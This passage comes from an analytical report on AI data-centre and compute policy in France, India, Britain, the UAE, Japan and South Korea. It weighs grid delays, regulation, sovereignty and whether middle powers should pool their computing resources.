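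OpenAI's reasons are also open to question. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, told Computer Weekly that energy and copyright were real concerns but unlikely to be the only ones, since OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and had reason to cut its risks. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable", because the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems. SoftBank's pledge to France seven weeks later gives his argument some support, but SoftBank wants to rent out buildings, so copyright rules affect it only through its tenants.

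A second British project, Nscale's £2 billion data centre in Loughton, Essex, then lost Microsoft's backing. Microsoft had planned to fund a supercomputer there with more than 23,000 GPUs but pulled out in October, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). Nscale had expected power by the end of 2026, but the connection has slipped to the 2030s. The company says it will look for other sources of power. Microsoft is still working with Nscale in Norway, Portugal and the United States, under contracts worth $44 billion. A tenant at Bosquel could likewise drop the site but keep working with its developer if the grid connection there were late.

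Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has proposed a refundable fee to deter speculative projects, and France might copy it. Signed offers to connect large users rose from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, and data centres accounted for at least 80 GW. Ofgem wants large data-centre developers to pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept an offer. They would get the money back once the site had power, but lose it if they left the queue early. For a 1 GW campus, the fee would be roughly £240 million to £710 million, enough to discourage a developer from reserving the same capacity in three places. It would also favour rich companies over smaller ones.

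Britain's growth minister said in November that data-centre construction would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). But Computer Weekly judged that the country will miss its official target of 6 GW of AI-ready capacity by 2030 unless operators speed up.

**The United Arab Emirates** offers cheap energy, state money and quick approval. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1 GW data centre for OpenAI and its partners, on a campus near Abu Dhabi. The campus could eventually reach 5 GW, which would match SoftBank's whole plan for France. Stargate UAE was under construction in November 2025, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), and the partners planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026.

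In exchange for this speed, the Emirates depend on Washington, which has to license exports of the chips. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) compares the Emirates with India and concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, though they can still avoid relying entirely on one superpower.

The Emirates are also one of France's main investors, through MGX's share in Campus AI. *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, recommends such partnerships as a practical way for Europe to add capacity and use a wider range of providers. They do offer more choice, but a French company that rented computing in Abu Dhabi would depend on the Emirati government as well as the American one, and a French court would find it harder to help if something went wrong.

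**Japan** has taken a more cautious approach to power. Chatham House describes the country's "Watt-Bit" plan as an attempt to get more out of existing infrastructure and reform planning rules. Japan's main public AI project, Noetra, aims to build models for robots and factories. It has 44 investors and plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Noetra expects its first main model around the 2028 financial year and a more advanced one for robotics around 2030. SoftBank, which plans to rent out buildings in France, is taking part in Noetra's research.

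**South Korea** has concentrated on models and memory chips. Its government supports several groups of companies that compete to build Korean models. Epoch AI listed eight South Korean models as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. South Korea also makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need, which gives it something to bargain with that neither France nor India has.

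The national projects are mostly small next to the commercial sites:

| Project | Chips | Approximate power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK, first stage | 8,000 | 17 MW | Paused in April 2026 |
| Stargate UK, full size | 31,000 | 65 MW | Paused in April 2026 |
| Loughton, Britain | Over 23,000 | 50 MW | Microsoft left in October 2026 |
| Noetra, Japan | 27,500 | 60 MW or more | Planned |
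| IndiaAI Mission | 38,231 | 50 MW | Available to rent |
| Stargate UAE | Not given | 1,000 MW | Under construction in November 2025 |
| SoftBank, first phase in France | Tenants will choose | 3,100 MW | No construction known to have begun |

The first four power figures use the Abilene ratio, and Rubin chips probably draw more power than the chips at Abilene. A 50 MW cluster can still train useful models and serve a country's researchers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts a project as "sovereign AI" only if a government backs it with substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. The IndiaAI Mission clearly meets that test, but SoftBank's and Amazon's pledges do not because neither relies on a large public investment.

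### Are France and India rivals or partners?

Macron and Modi have presented themselves as partners since February 2025, when they co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. India hosted the next summit a year later. Energy Connects reported that Macron sees closer technological ties with India as a way to rely less on the United States and China. He has also tried to attract more Indian students to France.

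Macron and Modi met again in Nice on 14 June 2026. They agreed to create a joint working group on AI and adopted an "Innovation Roadmap 2030", according to PMINDIA (2026), the website of the Indian prime minister's office. French and Indian institutions also signed 19 agreements. The same day, the two leaders opened Bharat Innovates, a three-day event for Indian start-ups, universities and investors (Euronews, *Macron and Modi meet in France for Indian tech showcase*, 2026). A few days later, India was the AI partner country at VivaTech, which gave its companies another chance to find French customers and investors.

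None of this has added compute. The Indian account of the Nice talks mentions no shared data centre, no budget for the working group and no plan to let either country's researchers use the other's machines.

Nuclear power could be the more useful part of the talks. India passed the SHANTI Act to expand nuclear energy, and the government told Parliament that this would help supply data centres, possibly from small reactors. Macron and Modi discussed working together on such reactors. Indian data centres most lack steady low-carbon power, which France knows how to produce. But EDF has been discussing six large reactors at Jaitapur, in Maharashtra, for well over a decade without starting to build them, so French reactors won't supply Amazon's sites by 2030.

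Distance and data rules limit commercial rivalry between France and India. A chatbot user in Lyon gets faster answers from Bosquel than from Mumbai, and a bank in Pune has to keep its payment data in India. France competes more directly with Britain, Spain and the Nordic countries, and India with Singapore and Malaysia. France and India compete with each other mainly for work that can run anywhere, such as training a model or processing a large archive overnight. India's tax exemption helps it attract this work, while France has the advantage of cleaner electricity. Both countries also rely on the same limited supply of Nvidia chips and the same budgets at Amazon and Microsoft.

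France and India disagree more about how closely to work with Washington. India joined the American-led Pax Silica group in February 2026, but France at first opposed membership for the European Union, which joined only in late June, according to Brookings. Chatham House describes several paths for middle powers, including aligning with one superpower and hedging between partners. India has moved closer to American companies and to the US government on chips, while Macron has looked for money in Japan, the Emirates and Canada. Both countries still depend on the same American suppliers, so they differ partly in style. Still, the difference would make it harder for their joint working group to agree on anything that Washington disliked.

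### Should such countries pool their compute?

The case for pooling grew stronger in June 2026, when the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil call this a reminder of how much other countries depend on American decisions. They expect Washington to restrict access more often if the best models pull further ahead of the free alternatives.

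Building a competing model is too expensive for most countries alone. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion that five American companies expect to invest in 2026. The G7 countries other than the United States could cover the annual cost with a little over half a percent of their combined GDP, but they would have to pay for years before knowing whether the model was any good.

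Others propose sharing only some of the work. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that countries pool the first and most expensive stage of training, along with specialised data, and concentrate on making AI reliable enough for demanding industries. Brookings recommends shared training runs and computing, with each country building its own applications on top. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions. Brookings cites Airbus as a model because it had its own balance sheet and firm orders from airlines. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and produced no rival to the American companies.

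Countries could also cooperate on what they offer investors. Suppose a developer wants one site, and France values the project at €500 million and Britain at €400 million. If they bid against each other, France has to offer slightly more than €400 million to win, and keeps less than €100 million of the benefit. If they agree to offer no more than €100 million each, France might win the project and keep €400 million. But each government would be tempted to break the agreement, and the developer could go to a third country. EU state-aid rules already limit such bidding between member states, but not between France and non-members such as Britain and India.

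France's separate deal with SoftBank may not produce running chips any sooner than the European Union's programme of large AI computing sites, although speed is the usual argument for bidding separately. The EU announced its programme in February 2025 and opened a tender for up to seven sites only on 30 July 2026. Member states spent part of that time competing to host them. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. Macron got SoftBank's pledge in about two months, but Bosquel is now unlikely to open before the end of 2029, while the first EU sites are due around mid-2028.

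Pooling also wouldn't remove the main dependence, because a shared European, Japanese or Indian cluster would still run on Nvidia chips that Washington could refuse to license. Pooling might even provoke a refusal. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling countries they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation, and the department may never have sent the letter, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a group of middle powers.

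A different objection is that countries don't need to own the compute. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers should compete to put frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. A hospital in Lyon or Hyderabad benefits from a good model wherever the model runs. This is persuasive as long as countries have access to the models, and the June episode showed that they may lose it. Leicht has now made both arguments, and they are compatible if a country adopts the best foreign models while helping to pay for a fallback. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) calls complete self-reliance an illusion, which is a reason to choose carefully what to build.

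Some countries have started to cooperate in pairs. Canada and Germany formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, and two months later the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy its German rival Aleph Alpha. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, visited Europe in September. *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) linked his trip to the same search for alternatives. A merger of two companies is easier to arrange than a treaty, and the combined developer can spread its training costs over more customers.

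Pooling seems most useful for research computing and training runs, where several countries want the same thing and none can afford much of it. It makes less sense for commercial data centres, because investors choose sites for their power and land, and only one country can host each centre. France and India could begin with a small exchange, giving Indian start-ups time on French machines and French researchers time on unused GPUs in India's programme. The working group they created in Nice could arrange this without a new data centre, although each government would have to persuade its taxpayers to subsidise foreign users.
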